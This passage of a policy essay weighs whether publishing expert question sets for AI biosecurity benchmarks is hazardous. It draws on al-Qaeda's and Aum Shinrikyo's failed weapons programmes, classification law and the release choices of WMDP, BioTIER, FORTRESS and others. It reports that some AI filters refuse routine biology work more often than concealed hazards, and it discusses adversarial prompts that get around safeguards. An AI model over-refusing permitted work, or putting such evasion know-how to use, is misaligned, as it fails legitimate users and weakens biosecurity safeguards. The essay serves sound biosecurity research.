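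The memo also contains evidence that pointers to sources can save a reader some searching. Zawahiri wrote that a book he had been reading on the subject had led him to further references, which he attached in the hope that someone could obtain them. But he thought that "looking for a specialist" would be faster, safer and cheaper than relying on their own research.

The specialist, a Pakistani microbiologist, failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about the lack of money. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, who had a bachelor's degree, had to abandon the laboratory when the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001.

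Analysts disagree about how advanced the programme was. Its initial budget was only $2,000 to $4,000. But Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the CIA's task force on al-Qaeda and weapons of mass destruction, called the anthrax project "sophisticated" in a Harvard Belfer Center publication. A US commission concluded in 2005 that the biological programme was further ahead than intelligence agencies had first thought. Harmouch, who runs a national security consultancy, denies that al-Qaeda lacked the technical ability and credits counterterrorism for the absence of a successful attack on the United States.

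This case supports the idea of an attention hazard, but public warnings differ from expert questions. Cohen warned that biological weapons were devastating, and other officials stressed that they were easy to make. A list of hard technical questions shows that there are many ways to fail. It could help someone who has already decided to try, but discourage someone who had believed the warnings.

Bostrom points out that secrecy can also draw attention, because attackers who learn that someone is hiding an idea may take this as a sign that it is worth having. An author who announces that a list is too dangerous to publish therefore gives attackers some reason to look for it or try to reconstruct it.

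### Aum Shinrikyo's failure

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose attack Tenet had in mind, provides the main historical evidence that knowing what to do may not be enough. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, summarises its findings.

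The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then virology at doctoral level. In the early 1990s the cult released large amounts of material that it hoped would spread botulinum toxin and, later, anthrax. These releases appear to have harmed nobody, including members who accidentally exposed themselves.

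Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium. Two important members said the team knew it had a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax and planned to make it lethal. Bleek thinks the method they may have had in mind was almost certainly beyond them. If the two members' account is right, the cult had correctly identified one of its bottlenecks but could not get past it, and a list of questions would not have helped it do so.

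The cult was much more successful with chemical weapons. Its sarin attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed 20 people, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), published by the think tank CNAS. It quotes Richard Danzig explaining that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas someone with the right training in chemistry can follow a recipe. This suggests that a list of chemical questions may be more hazardous than an equally detailed biological one, because written information helps a chemist more than it helps someone growing bacteria.

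One very odd group is limited evidence about others. Bleek attributes the biological failures as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and thinks future groups may be less inept. CNAS also reports that police activity led the cult to shelve its programmes several times, and that senior members exaggerated their progress to please the leader, Shoko Asahara. Self-checking with a good set of questions might have addressed that last problem by helping Asahara detect the exaggeration.

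Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like Aum into unproductive work. Bleek doubts that the US government planned this. Still, the cult's work on bacteria took time that it could have spent on sarin, so drawing an attacker's attention to a weapon may occasionally make the attacker less dangerous.

### How strong is the tacit-knowledge objection?

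Some scholars of biological weapons consider Aum's experience typical. According to a George Mason University summary (2024), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that acquiring the necessary knowledge is a major barrier, and that even a thorough understanding of civilian uses of biological agents does not easily translate into making weapons. Much of the difficulty comes from how scientists learn from one another and share their practices. She thinks AI does not remove this barrier, because new tools create problems that require new expertise.

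Kathleen Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) makes the related argument that threat assessments concentrate on materials and technology and neglect the skills and working relationships that scientists need to use them. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* makes a similar criticism of more recent assessments of AI. It adds that a weapons programme has to integrate many stages of development, which is a separate problem from completing each one. On this view, someone who had found and overcome all 20 bottlenecks in the example above might still fail.

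Laboratory studies provide some support. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the premise that people untrained in biology often lack skill more than knowledge. In the *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* trial, novices attempted five laboratory tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and AI gave them no statistically significant overall benefit. If access to an AI that could answer their questions made so little measurable difference to novices, the questions alone would presumably make even less.

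However, the result does not extend to work done at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI models did substantially better on computer-based tasks than novices with only the internet, and beat expert scores on several benchmarks. The tacit-knowledge objection probably also applies less to cyberattacks, which involve no bench work.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reject the objection for biology too, arguing that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. Their evidence includes a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and past efforts to document how to produce viruses. The bomb-maker is a good counterexample to the claim that weapons always require an apprenticeship. But he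 succeeded in chemistry, where Danzig also expects written instructions to be more useful, so his case is weaker evidence about growing bacteria or viruses.

The objection is also weaker against expert questions than against textbooks. Tacit knowledge includes manual skill, which no list can convey, but it also includes knowing what tends to go wrong and which signs to watch for. Donoughe describes the Virology Capabilities Test as covering information that may not appear in any paper and that experienced colleagues pass on in person. A virologist who writes a question about a particular failure puts a small part of that knowledge in writing. This matters most to a reader who already has the manual skill, such as a trained biologist moving into an unfamiliar speciality, and would do little for a novice.

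### Lists that official bodies chose to publish

A rule against publishing any list that draws attention to dangerous research would have barred some well-known official lists. In 2004 the US National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. It names seven types of "experiments of concern", including those that would make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible. The committee wanted experts to review such experiments before scientists carried them out or published the results. A 2012 US government policy on hazardous research included a very similar list.

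The US government's select agent list is more specific. It names several dozen pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to health or agriculture, and laboratories must register before they work with them. It also marks a top tier of agents that carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, so an attacker can see which ones the authorities fear most.

Officials published these lists because scientists can't follow rules about a secret set of experiments or organisms. The lists are also fairly coarse. The Fink report gives categories of experiment, and many of the select agents were notorious long before the list existed, some because governments had tried to make weapons from them. The lists mostly repeat what a determined reader could already find. Neither identifies obscure bottlenecks like those in the 1,000-step example, where a project is likely to fail.

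Neither list is known to have helped an attacker, but this is weak evidence of safety because such help would be hard to detect. Zawahiri's memo was found only because a journalist happened to buy the computers that held it. The official lists are better evidence that the benefits of publishing can outweigh an attention hazard when thousands of people need the information. Far fewer people need a set of expert questions for training and testing AI models, so there is less to gain from publishing it.

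## When does a set of questions become a plan?

Nobody could use the official lists as a plan, because they contain nothing about how one item leads to the next. A set of questions that covers a whole project in detail could be more useful as a plan, even if each question is harmless. The best-documented example is the Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework, which Ackerman and colleagues described in three papers in December 2025.

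### From nine categories to 1,010 prompts

The framework covers only bacterial weapons so far. Its purpose is to show where in the course of an attack a model would help, which a total score may not show. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models that each answer 100 questions, ten on each of ten measures of risk. One model gets four right on every measure, while the other gets all ten right on five measures and none on the rest. The second model scores higher, 50 to 40, but whether it is more dangerous depends on which five measures it did well on.

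To make such comparisons possible, the team organised its material into five levels. The examples in the table are for the museum theft.

| Level | Who wrote it | Number | Museum example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | The research team, with corrections from ten biosecurity experts | 9 | Removing the painting |
| Element | The same people | 27 | Choosing a way out |
| Task | The same ten experts | 117 | Obtain transport papers |
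| Query | Seven experts and eight non-experts | 2,991, cut to 1,361 | Who can approve a loan at short notice? |
| Prompt | Prompt writers, people playing attackers, and existing benchmarks | Over 7,000, cut to 1,010 | The same question about a named museum |

The ten experts work or have worked for organizations including the White House science office, the FBI and Johns Hopkins University. The team asked them for tasks specific to biological weapons and unlikely to change for at least five years, so the benchmark would not go out of date. That stability would also keep the list useful to an attacker for longer than the museum's guard rota. The experts marked each task as essential or helpful, noted whether it applied to every attack or only to some, and estimated how much AI could help with it.

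The non-experts who wrote queries stood in for attackers who know little biology. Most were graduate students or people with similar training. At least three people worked on each task, and five worked on tasks where the experts thought AI could help extensively. They produced about 26 queries per task. The researchers then dropped queries that were unintelligible or easy to answer without AI, merged duplicates, and set aside queries about terrorism in general.

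A query is a question that an attacker would need answered, while a prompt is the text that someone gives a model. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) collected candidate prompts and removed duplicates, poor-quality prompts, and prompts that would not reveal uplift. The remaining 1,010 prompts make up the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3).

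### What the authors released

In the first paper's note on information hazards, the authors explain why they published the categories and elements but gave only vetted users access to the ordered list of 117 tasks, the possible "blueprint" mentioned earlier.

An appendix gives only the names of the last four categories, which contain 11 of the 27 elements. It says the details were withheld after an information hazard review, and offers the full version on request to people with a record in AI safety. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's view that the elements add nothing substantial to the literature. Perhaps the review came after the first note was written, and was stricter.

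The note does not mention the queries. The paper prints several of them and a few tasks as samples. The authors discuss the hazard of the tasks and queries together only in the limitations section. They think the full set might help an attacker "to an unknown extent" and want a formal assessment before anyone shares it widely.

Researchers can publish a few sample queries and still restrict the full list, because a handful of queries from different tasks reveals neither the order of the tasks nor what the others are. The benchmark's merits are harder to separate from its hazards, because the coverage that makes it a good test would also make it a good plan. In describing what they achieved, Ackerman and colleagues call the full set a "comprehensive blueprint" of the threat process.

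### Missing answers and missing steps

The third paper gives a different reason for thinking that B3 is fairly safe. Many benchmarks replace the most dangerous pathogens with less dangerous stand-ins. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, wanted to name real ones, because what a model knows about a pathogen with a military history may differ from what it knows about the stand-in. They argue that naming them is less hazardous because B3 comes without standard answers. (They also made versions with placeholders instead of names.)

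This argument is sound but limited. An answer key for a named pathogen could contain instructions for working with it. An open question that names the pathogen mostly reveals that someone considers it dangerous, which official lists often reveal already. The drawback is that the test can't be scored automatically, so in the pilot 15 experts rated a model's replies, each reading roughly 200 to 400.

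But the authors go further in their conclusion, claiming that "information hazard is minimized" because the correct answers are not online. That doesn't follow. Leaving out the answers reduces the data hazard, but the authors restricted the task list because of its order and completeness, which don't depend on the answers. They also designed each prompt to be traceable to its task, so anyone with all 1,010 labeled prompts could reconstruct much of the restricted list.

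The two positions are compatible if the third paper's argument is only about naming pathogens. Leaving out the answers and leaving out the task list can't replace each other, because the first makes it safer to name a pathogen and the second makes it harder to see how the parts of an attack connect.

The prompts were also sorted by the reason for including them, and these labels could be informative too. Some prompts ask for information that may not be on the web at all, some require analysis or several hours of searching, and others were included because ordinary searches gave wrong answers. The labels help a developer interpret the results, but they would also show an attacker which questions are worth putting to an AI model.

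### What order and completeness add

Order probably matters less than completeness. The ten experts' comments showed that the process often loops back and can follow several routes, which is why the scheme is called a "schema" rather than the more usual "chain". The published categories already suggest a rough sequence, and someone who had the tasks in random order could probably sort most of them by common sense.

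It is harder to work out whether a list of questions is complete. As the bottleneck example showed, a list known to be complete lets a searcher safely stop early, which they couldn't do without knowing how many bottlenecks there are.

Suppose a project requires 50 steps, and a planner has a 2% chance of overlooking each one and a 95% chance of successfully carrying out each step they know about. Without a list, the chance of overlooking none is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A complete list raises it to 100%. The chance of then carrying out all 50 steps successfully is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%. The list therefore nearly triples the overall chance of success, from about 2.8% to 7.7%, but the project still fails more than nine times out of ten because the list doesn't improve the planner's skill.

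The calculation probably exaggerates the benefit, since planners often notice a missing step when they get stuck. It also assumes that the list is complete. Ackerman and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody on their project had planned or carried out a biological attack, so they relied on past cases and deduction. A reader who trusted an incomplete list might stop looking for missing steps too early.

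Test designers still have good reasons to want full coverage. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biological benchmark for AI agents, recommends that a benchmark's tasks correspond to the steps of a pathway to harm, so that the results show whether a model could complete the whole pathway. It also recommends minimising information hazards, which conflicts with the first aim.

Scoring schemes have the same problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a study in which people without scientific training wrote laboratory protocols with the help of AI. Graders scored the protocols on 14 indicators, which covered the stages and were weighted by their importance to overall success. Such a scheme could easily amount to a plan with the most important parts marked, and the developers took care that the final version would not itself be an information hazard.

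### The US rule on compilations

Governments had to decide how to treat collections of harmless information long before they worried about AI. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) governs the classification of US national security information. Section 1.7(e) allows officials to classify a compilation of existing unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the usual standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal.

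The rule still appears to be in force. In August 2026, the implementing directive of the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the classification system, still cited the order as its authority.

The ordered task list might well meet the test in section 1.7(e), because it shows which actions an attack requires and how they fit together, and the executive order allows officials to classify information about developing weapons of mass destruction. A few sample queries would almost certainly not meet it, because together they reveal no relationship that the individual queries don't already reveal.

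However, the order covers only information that the US government owns or controls, or that someone produces by or for it. It would not normally apply to a list that a company or university wrote for its own purposes. Nuclear weapons may be an exception, since separate rules under the Atomic Energy Act apply to them. Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee, noted in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991) that those rules did not explicitly require the government to own or control the information.

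The compilation rule could also apply to tests that the government commissions. A June 2026 executive order set up a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models, according to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026).

Under the 2009 order, officials must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. To classify it, they must also be able to identify or describe the damage they expect from disclosure. This differs from the usual advice on information hazards. Lewis and colleagues, for example, treat uncertainty about a biological hazard as a reason for caution. The difference is partly because the order also has to keep the government from hiding too much from its citizens. An author who delays publishing a list of questions doesn't create that danger, although the delay does keep other researchers from using the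 list.

### Textbooks are compilations too

One objection to treating a collection of harmless facts as dangerous is that every textbook might then be suspect. Quist, writing under an earlier executive order, defended a version of this objection. Quist argued that an adversary can independently collect items that are all unclassified, so classifying the collection protects nothing, has drawbacks, and makes classification less credible. Quist compared a secret to a jigsaw puzzle. If the finished picture must stay secret, at least one piece must too. Quist also argued that if releasing each item causes no damage, releasing all of them causes none.

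This last argument assumes that the damage from each item adds up, which is often false. In the bottleneck example, the last item a searcher learned was worth far more than the first. The puzzle argument is better, but we can't keep one piece secret when all the pieces are already in the scientific literature.

Quist's own rule allows a reply to the objection. It exempts a compilation from classification only if the compiler has added nothing of substance, as when a clerk copies property boundaries from public records onto a map. Experts add something of substance when they select the reliable data from a larger body of information or comment on its quality. Quist's examples are technical handbooks and scientific review articles.

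A textbook is therefore an expert compilation too, but this doesn't make it dangerous. Under Quist's rule, that depends on whether the part the expert added is sensitive, alone or in combination with the rest. The editor of a chemistry handbook adds judgements about which measurements to trust, while the experts behind the Biothreat task list added judgements about which actions an attack requires. Similarly, a locksmith's manual covers every common lock, while a list for a particular kind of burglary covers only what that burglary requires.

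The reply would not justify restricting every long list. Quist rejected an exception for compilations that take a great deal of work but no expertise. The Manhattan Project's guideline for substantial effort was 15 person-years. By Quist's standard, a list that a clerk could assemble from published questions should stay public however long the clerk took. The case for restricting the Biothreat task list therefore has to rest on the experts' judgement, not on the time they spent.

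### How many questions are too many?

US courts have ruled on both order and completeness, although they tend to defer to the government on national security. In a 1978 case that Quist describes, someone requested the titles of National Security Council memoranda. Many of the titles were unclassified, but officials argued that the chronological list would reveal the focus and timing of American foreign policy concerns. The court allowed the Council to withhold the whole list, but left open whether the requester might be entitled to an edited list in scrambled order.

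In 1982 the courts considered a reporter's request for the ratings of all 168 major US Army combat units. An Army regulation described a single unit's ratings as unclassified. A lower court ordered the Army to release them all, partly because different people could have requested them one at a time. An appeals court reversed that order, accepting among other things that the full set was more sensitive than its parts.

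Neither ruling settles how much of a list is safe to release. Quist cites a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. It is unclear how officials should classify 23 locations, or 499.

For a set of questions, the answer depends partly on how the questions are distributed. Suppose that B3's 1,010 prompts are spread evenly over the 117 tasks, at about 8.6 per task, and that someone publishes a random fraction *f* of them. The chance that a given task has no published prompt is about (1 − *f*)^8.6, so the expected number of tasks with at least one is:

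$$N(f) = 117\left[1 - (1-f)^{8.6}\right]$$

| Share of prompts published | Number of prompts | Tasks with at least one published prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 101 | 70 |
| 25% | about 250 | 107 |
| 50% | 505 | nearly all 117 |

Ten prompts therefore reveal little about the full range of tasks, but a random quarter of the set touches on more than nine tasks in ten. Publishing a random half would reveal nearly as complete a list of tasks as publishing everything. The real figures would be somewhat lower, because the prompts are unlikely to be spread evenly across tasks and readers could not always infer a task from a single prompt. To leave real gaps, an author would have to remove every question about certain tasks. Even then, readers might fill the gaps from lists published by others, much as several requesters could have pieced together the Army's ratings.

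## What have benchmark authors released, and how have they justified it?

The Biothreat authors published their upper headings and kept the ordered tasks for vetted users. Other teams vary widely in how much of their prompt sets they publish. One published thousands of questions with their answers, while another published two tasks out of 107. These teams often give only short reasons for their choices, and sometimes give none.

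### WMDP and its stand-in questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the most open of the large question sets, which is also one of the oldest. The set, whose name stands for "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy", has 4,157 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,520 concern biology, 2,225 cybersecurity and 412 chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions and answer key are public, so anyone can use them to score a model automatically.

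The authors published the test because AI companies were measuring dangerous knowledge in private, which made it hard for anyone else to study the problem. Unlearning researchers also had no shared way to show that a method worked. The authors could not leave out the answers because the test measures knowledge.

Li and colleagues made the questions safer by asking about precursors, neighbours or components of the dangerous knowledge, and not the dangerous knowledge itself. If that knowledge were a bakery's secret recipe for a loaf, a precursor question might ask how yeast behaves in the cold, and a neighbour question might ask about a similar loaf in a published cookbook. Someone who gets all of these wrong almost certainly can't bake the secret loaf, but someone who gets them all right may not be able to either. Similarly, Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that a model probably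 lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the model is dangerous.

They then filtered the questions:

1. Subject experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team dropped it immediately.
2. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those subjects.
3. Outside lawyers helped the team check the release against two sets of US export rules, one for arms and one for goods and technology with both civilian and military uses.

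The team also left out some topics, on the grounds that an open benchmark can't list every area of dual-use biology. It argued that some of the riskier areas it kept added little risk, because a low-skilled person could already find most of the material through routine online searches.

The team had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive, about 7% of the combined total, and kept them as a private test, which made it possible to check whether the public stand-ins work. Two open-weight models scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. On the public questions, unlearning reduced the smaller model's score from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Two models and one unlearning method are limited evidence. But if the result holds more widely, developers can track dangerous knowledge with fairly safe questions and have less need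 to publish dangerous ones.

WMDP is also the closest real example of removing the few most revealing items and publishing the rest, the strategy that the bottleneck calculation supported.

Harmless stand-ins are harder to use in refusal tests, because a model should answer most harmless questions. *SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) criticizes WMDP on this point, because its questions can't directly show whether a model declines harmful requests. Developers of refusal tests therefore have to write requests that a model should refuse, and then decide who may see them.

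### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test needs an answer key too, but its creators share its 322 questions only on request, and only with organisations that have a record in the field. Replacing the questions with ones whose answers anyone can look up would probably defeat the test's purpose, which is to measure practical experience.

One of the test's creators argues in AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* that AI companies should not offer expert virology help to someone who has just opened an account, but should remove the filters for researchers who can show that their work is beneficial. This argument is about answers, so it extends naturally to the test's answer key, which contains the same kind of help, but much less naturally to the questions alone.

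There are two other reasons not to publish the bare questions. A troubleshooting question can describe a method that nearly works, as the cheesemaker's question showed. Publication would also make the scores harder to interpret. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, about twice the virologists' average, and that comparison would mean much less if a model may have seen the questions during training.

### BioTIER's public taxonomy and private prompts

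BioTIER has no answer key, so it is a purer test of whether authors consider questions hazardous. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt had to win consensus approval over three rounds of review. Marshall and colleagues sorted them into three sets:

- *Catastrophe Avoidance* has 249 prompts on the narrowest and most dangerous topics. Models should refuse these for nearly everyone.
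- *Biomedical DURC* has 149 prompts on "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate research that someone could misuse. Models should refuse these for the public but could answer them for verified scientists.
- *Related Biology* has the 144 harmless prompts. Some are close to the boundary, such as conceptual questions about how viruses evolve.

The paper offers access to organisations with a record in AI safety research. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers as eligible users. Neither explains why the prompts are not public.

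The paper nevertheless lists all 53 themes in the taxonomy, with a short description and prompt count for each. It also gives the number of prompts about each of 63 pathogens and toxins on official control lists, and prints nine complete prompts, six of which a model should refuse to answer for ordinary users.

The paper names the themes on which safeguards are strong or too strict, but hides those on which they are weak. It "anonymized for safety" a high-risk theme that most models fail to refuse, and it uses codes for the other themes on which the best-protected models failed. It does name the themes of the ten prompts that every model refused, and the harmless themes that the most cautious models refused by mistake.

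This pattern suggests that the authors don't see much hazard in the topics themselves. That is a little surprising, because a list of the 17 themes that specialists consider most dangerous looks like a clear attention hazard. The authors may be less concerned because many of the themes are broad and resemble those in older documents such as the Fink report. They may also want AI companies to agree on what to refuse, which would be difficult with a secret list. The list of 29 themes that models should refuse is about as long as the Biothreat framework's list of 27 elements, so two teams independently judged roughly this level of detail acceptable, although the Biothreat authors withheld some of theirs.

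Readers can probably learn even less from the pathogen counts. Of the 63 agents, 48 have exactly two prompts each, which suggests that the writers tried to cover every agent on the official lists. The agents with the most prompts are among the most notorious.

The hidden name is a different kind of hazard because it would show an attacker which subject to raise with an AI model, though it would teach them no biology. It resembles a software flaw that the manufacturer hasn't fixed yet. Secrecy is useful until developers improve their safeguards, and SecureBio can tell them about the problem privately in the meantime.

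The authors' reason for withholding the other 533 prompts is harder to infer. They printed six that models should refuse, so they evidently don't think every such prompt is too dangerous to publish. They may think the full collection is hazardous, or they may want to keep the prompts out of training data. The paper better supports the second explanation. It warns that people with access could train models on the benchmark, and it mentions a hold-out set, prompts kept back to detect such training. It doesn't warn about attackers reading the prompts.

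### How open are the other sets?

*FORTRESS* (2025) tests whether AI safeguards withstand prompts worded to get around them. Its developer, Scale AI, reports that experts wrote more than 1,010 such prompts, of which 500 are public. According to Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, the public prompts cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activities, and use only unclassified information.

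Each public prompt comes with a rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions for grading a model's reply automatically. Rubrics should be checked for hazards separately, because they can contain parts of an answer. In the bakery example, the question "Does the reply say eighteen hours?" gives away the secret rising time, while "Does the reply give a rising time?" reveals almost nothing.

Scale AI's summary mentions the split between public and private prompts but gives no reason for it. If the company divided the prompts at random, the split does little to reduce the hazard, because a random half of a large set can cover nearly all of its topics, as the calculation for the Biothreat prompts showed. The private half would still be very useful for checking whether a model has trained on the public half. If the company instead held back the most sensitive prompts, the split could reduce the hazard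 considerably.

Publishing half the set has clearly helped outside researchers test models. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) used 180 pairs of FORTRESS prompts, each with an adversarial and a harmless version, along with 200 weapons-related prompts that the researchers generated using a taxonomy based on AI companies' safety frameworks. The case for restricting ordinary prompt sets is weaker because outsiders can make similar ones. This argument applies less to sets that record experts' practical experience.

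SOSBench has 3,000 prompts, divided equally among chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. Its public status is less clear. Jiang and colleagues call it open-source, but their ethical statement says they release the full set only under a licence that requires a login and "verified research usage".

They defend the release by arguing that the prompts come from unclassified, open material and contain no more harmful detail than the public can already find, and that the access controls reduce whatever risk remains. If the first claim is right, the controls can't do much to reduce the data hazard. The controls could still reduce an attention hazard, but that hazard seems small too, because the selection started from published rules. In chemistry, for example, the team took the substances with the highest ratings in a fire-safety standard, looked up their other names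 and formulas, and put these into request templates. A language model then rewrote the requests to make them more varied.

A better argument for the controls is that the prompts in the set are known to work on some models. The team tried the prompts on three small, weakly protected models and discarded any prompts that seemed unable to draw out a harmful answer. But the paper also includes the instructions for the language model that wrote the prompts and explains the rest of the process. Someone without access could make a similar set, so the controls would mostly just delay that person.

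In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) say they release their benchmark as a tool for developers, but only two of its 107 tasks are public. Fourteen specialists wrote the tasks for AI agents, which can open files and use software. Sixty-one tasks are routine analyses adapted from published research. The other 46 are fictional requests that look ordinary but hide a hazard, often in an attached data file.

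Nearly every combination of model and agent software refused the routine tasks more often than the concealed hazards. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed ones. Most refusals came from the AI companies' filters, which appeared to react to alarming words. The text of a concealed task is meant to look innocent, so a reader would learn little from it alone. They would learn more from the files, or from knowing which disguises work.

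The authors justify restricting access only by calling it "consistent with accepted biosecurity research practice". This appeals to custom and doesn't identify the harm they want to prevent. It also poorly fits the routine tasks, each of which comes with a reference to a published work where the task would have been relevant. Publishing those tasks would presumably add little hazard, although it could let developers train on the test.

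LatchBio, one of the organisations behind the benchmark, also invites readers of its summary *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* to explore "interactive trajectories", which are step-by-step records of an agent's work. These records can reveal the agent's task, so anyone who restricts access to the tasks has to edit the records too.

*ClearHarm* is a set of plainly harmful questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, available on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data. Its authors wanted questions that no developer's policy would permit a model to answer, because many questions in older tests are ambiguous. Blunt requests for help making a weapon are useful for testing jailbreaks, but they reveal little beyond what the person asking wants, so the release of *ClearHarm* is weak evidence about whether to publish the subtler questions that experts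 write.

### Chemical and cyber questions

Benchmark authors have not treated every kind of weapon alike. Cybersecurity is the largest part of WMDP, but its questions did not get the additional expert checks that the biology and chemistry questions did. About 65% of the cyber questions are about finding software weaknesses and turning them into working attacks, which Li and colleagues say is often the hardest stage of an attack. If lists that focus on a bottleneck were hazardous, the cyber questions should have been the most sensitive part of the benchmark.

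A list of expert cybersecurity questions probably isn't an information hazard, because answering many of them requires interpreting code or network traffic. A person can't learn that skill by reading the questions, and doesn't need a list to know that software flaws are hard to find. A question that described an unfixed flaw in a particular product would be much more hazardous because of that detail. Defenders use much of the same knowledge as attackers, which strengthens the case for publishing.

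The chemistry questions are a harder case, given Danzig's point that a trained chemist can follow a recipe. WMDP applied the same extra checks to chemistry as to biology, which seems like the least this point would require. It also published its chemistry categories, which run from obtaining materials to using the weapon, and the number of questions in each. The stages are fairly obvious, and the counts reveal more about how the test was designed than about where attempts fail.

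Among refusal tests, SOSBench has 500 chemistry prompts, but these focus on explosives, and it does not cover cybersecurity. BioTIER covers only biology so far, although SecureBio plans to extend it to chemical, radiological and nuclear topics. Decisions about biology questions may therefore guide decisions in other fields, even where the hazards differ.

### Hazard, contamination and law

Authors often give one reason for restricting a prompt set when two or three could apply, and different reasons call for different restrictions.

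The hazard of a question depends on what a malicious reader could learn from it. Rewording it doesn't reduce the hazard if the reader could learn the same thing from the new version, and the passage of time may not reduce it either. Sharing the questions with a trustworthy AI company is fairly safe.

Contamination, which happens when test questions enter a model's training data, is a problem even if every question is harmless. Suppose a model can answer 40% of the questions in a field but has memorised the answers to 30% of a test. Its expected score is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40, or 58%, which is 18 percentage points above its real ability. A refusal test can mislead in a similar way if a developer trains a model to decline the exact prompts on the test but the model still answers similar ones.

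A hold-out set can expose this. If a model refuses 90% of the shared prompts but only 60% of 100 comparable prompts that nobody outside the team has seen, the 30-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error of the second figure is about 5 percentage points.

AI developers are among the safest recipients if the concern is hazard, but the riskiest if it is contamination, because they train the models. For this reason, BioTIER gives developers access but withholds some prompts. Contamination stops mattering once a test is retired, so an author who still refuses to publish the old questions must have another reason.

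Concerns about contamination don't always require keeping a benchmark secret. Li and colleagues published WMDP even though they thought many of its biology questions came from papers already in models' training data. For unlearning research, they assumed that the methods being tested would not use the benchmark's own questions. This approach relies on researchers' honesty, but it allows the questions to be public.

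The law may not restrict the same information that experts consider dangerous. WMDP removed sensitive questions and also checked its release against export rules. Those rules can apply to sharing technical information with foreign nationals, so vetting recipients may not be enough to comply. FORTRESS uses only unclassified information, which avoids one legal problem, but unclassified information can still be hazardous.

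The table compares what each team released with the reasons it gave.

| Set | Contents | What is public | Who can get the rest | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry | All 4,157, with answers | Nobody outside the team, for 122 sensitive biology questions | Hazard, with a separate check for export law |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 questions on laboratory problems, with answers | Descriptions and results | Organisations with a record in the field, on request | A co-author's public argument is about the hazard of expert answers |
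| BioTIER | 542 biology prompts without an answer key | Taxonomy, counts and nine prompts | AI developers and vetted researchers, on request | Hazard for the hidden theme name, contamination for the hold-out set, none for the other prompts |
| FORTRESS | More than 1,010 adversarial prompts on weapons, terrorism and crime | 500 prompts with grading rubrics | Scale AI's summary does not say | None in Scale AI's summary |
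| SOSBench | 3,000 prompts in six sciences, including 500 in chemistry | Paper, method and examples | Verified researchers, under licence | Hazard |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | 107 biology tasks for AI agents | Two tasks | The paper says only that access is restricted | Accepted practice in biosecurity research |

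## Do models that answer freely make question lists more dangerous?

Questions without answers used to leave the reader with a lot of work. Zawahiri had a book and a set of references, and still thought al-Qaeda needed a specialist. Today a reader can put each question to an AI model, and many models will answer, which seems to make a published list more dangerous. But a reader can also ask a model which questions to ask, and may then not need the list.

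### Three chances multiplied together

To get past a difficult step, someone has to know what to ask, get a good answer and carry it out. Let *q* be the chance of knowing what to ask, *a* the chance of then getting a good answer, and *c* the chance of carrying out a good answer. The chance of getting past the step is:

$$P = q \cdot a \cdot c$$

A list mainly raises *q*. If it raises *q* from *q*₀ to *q*₁, it adds:

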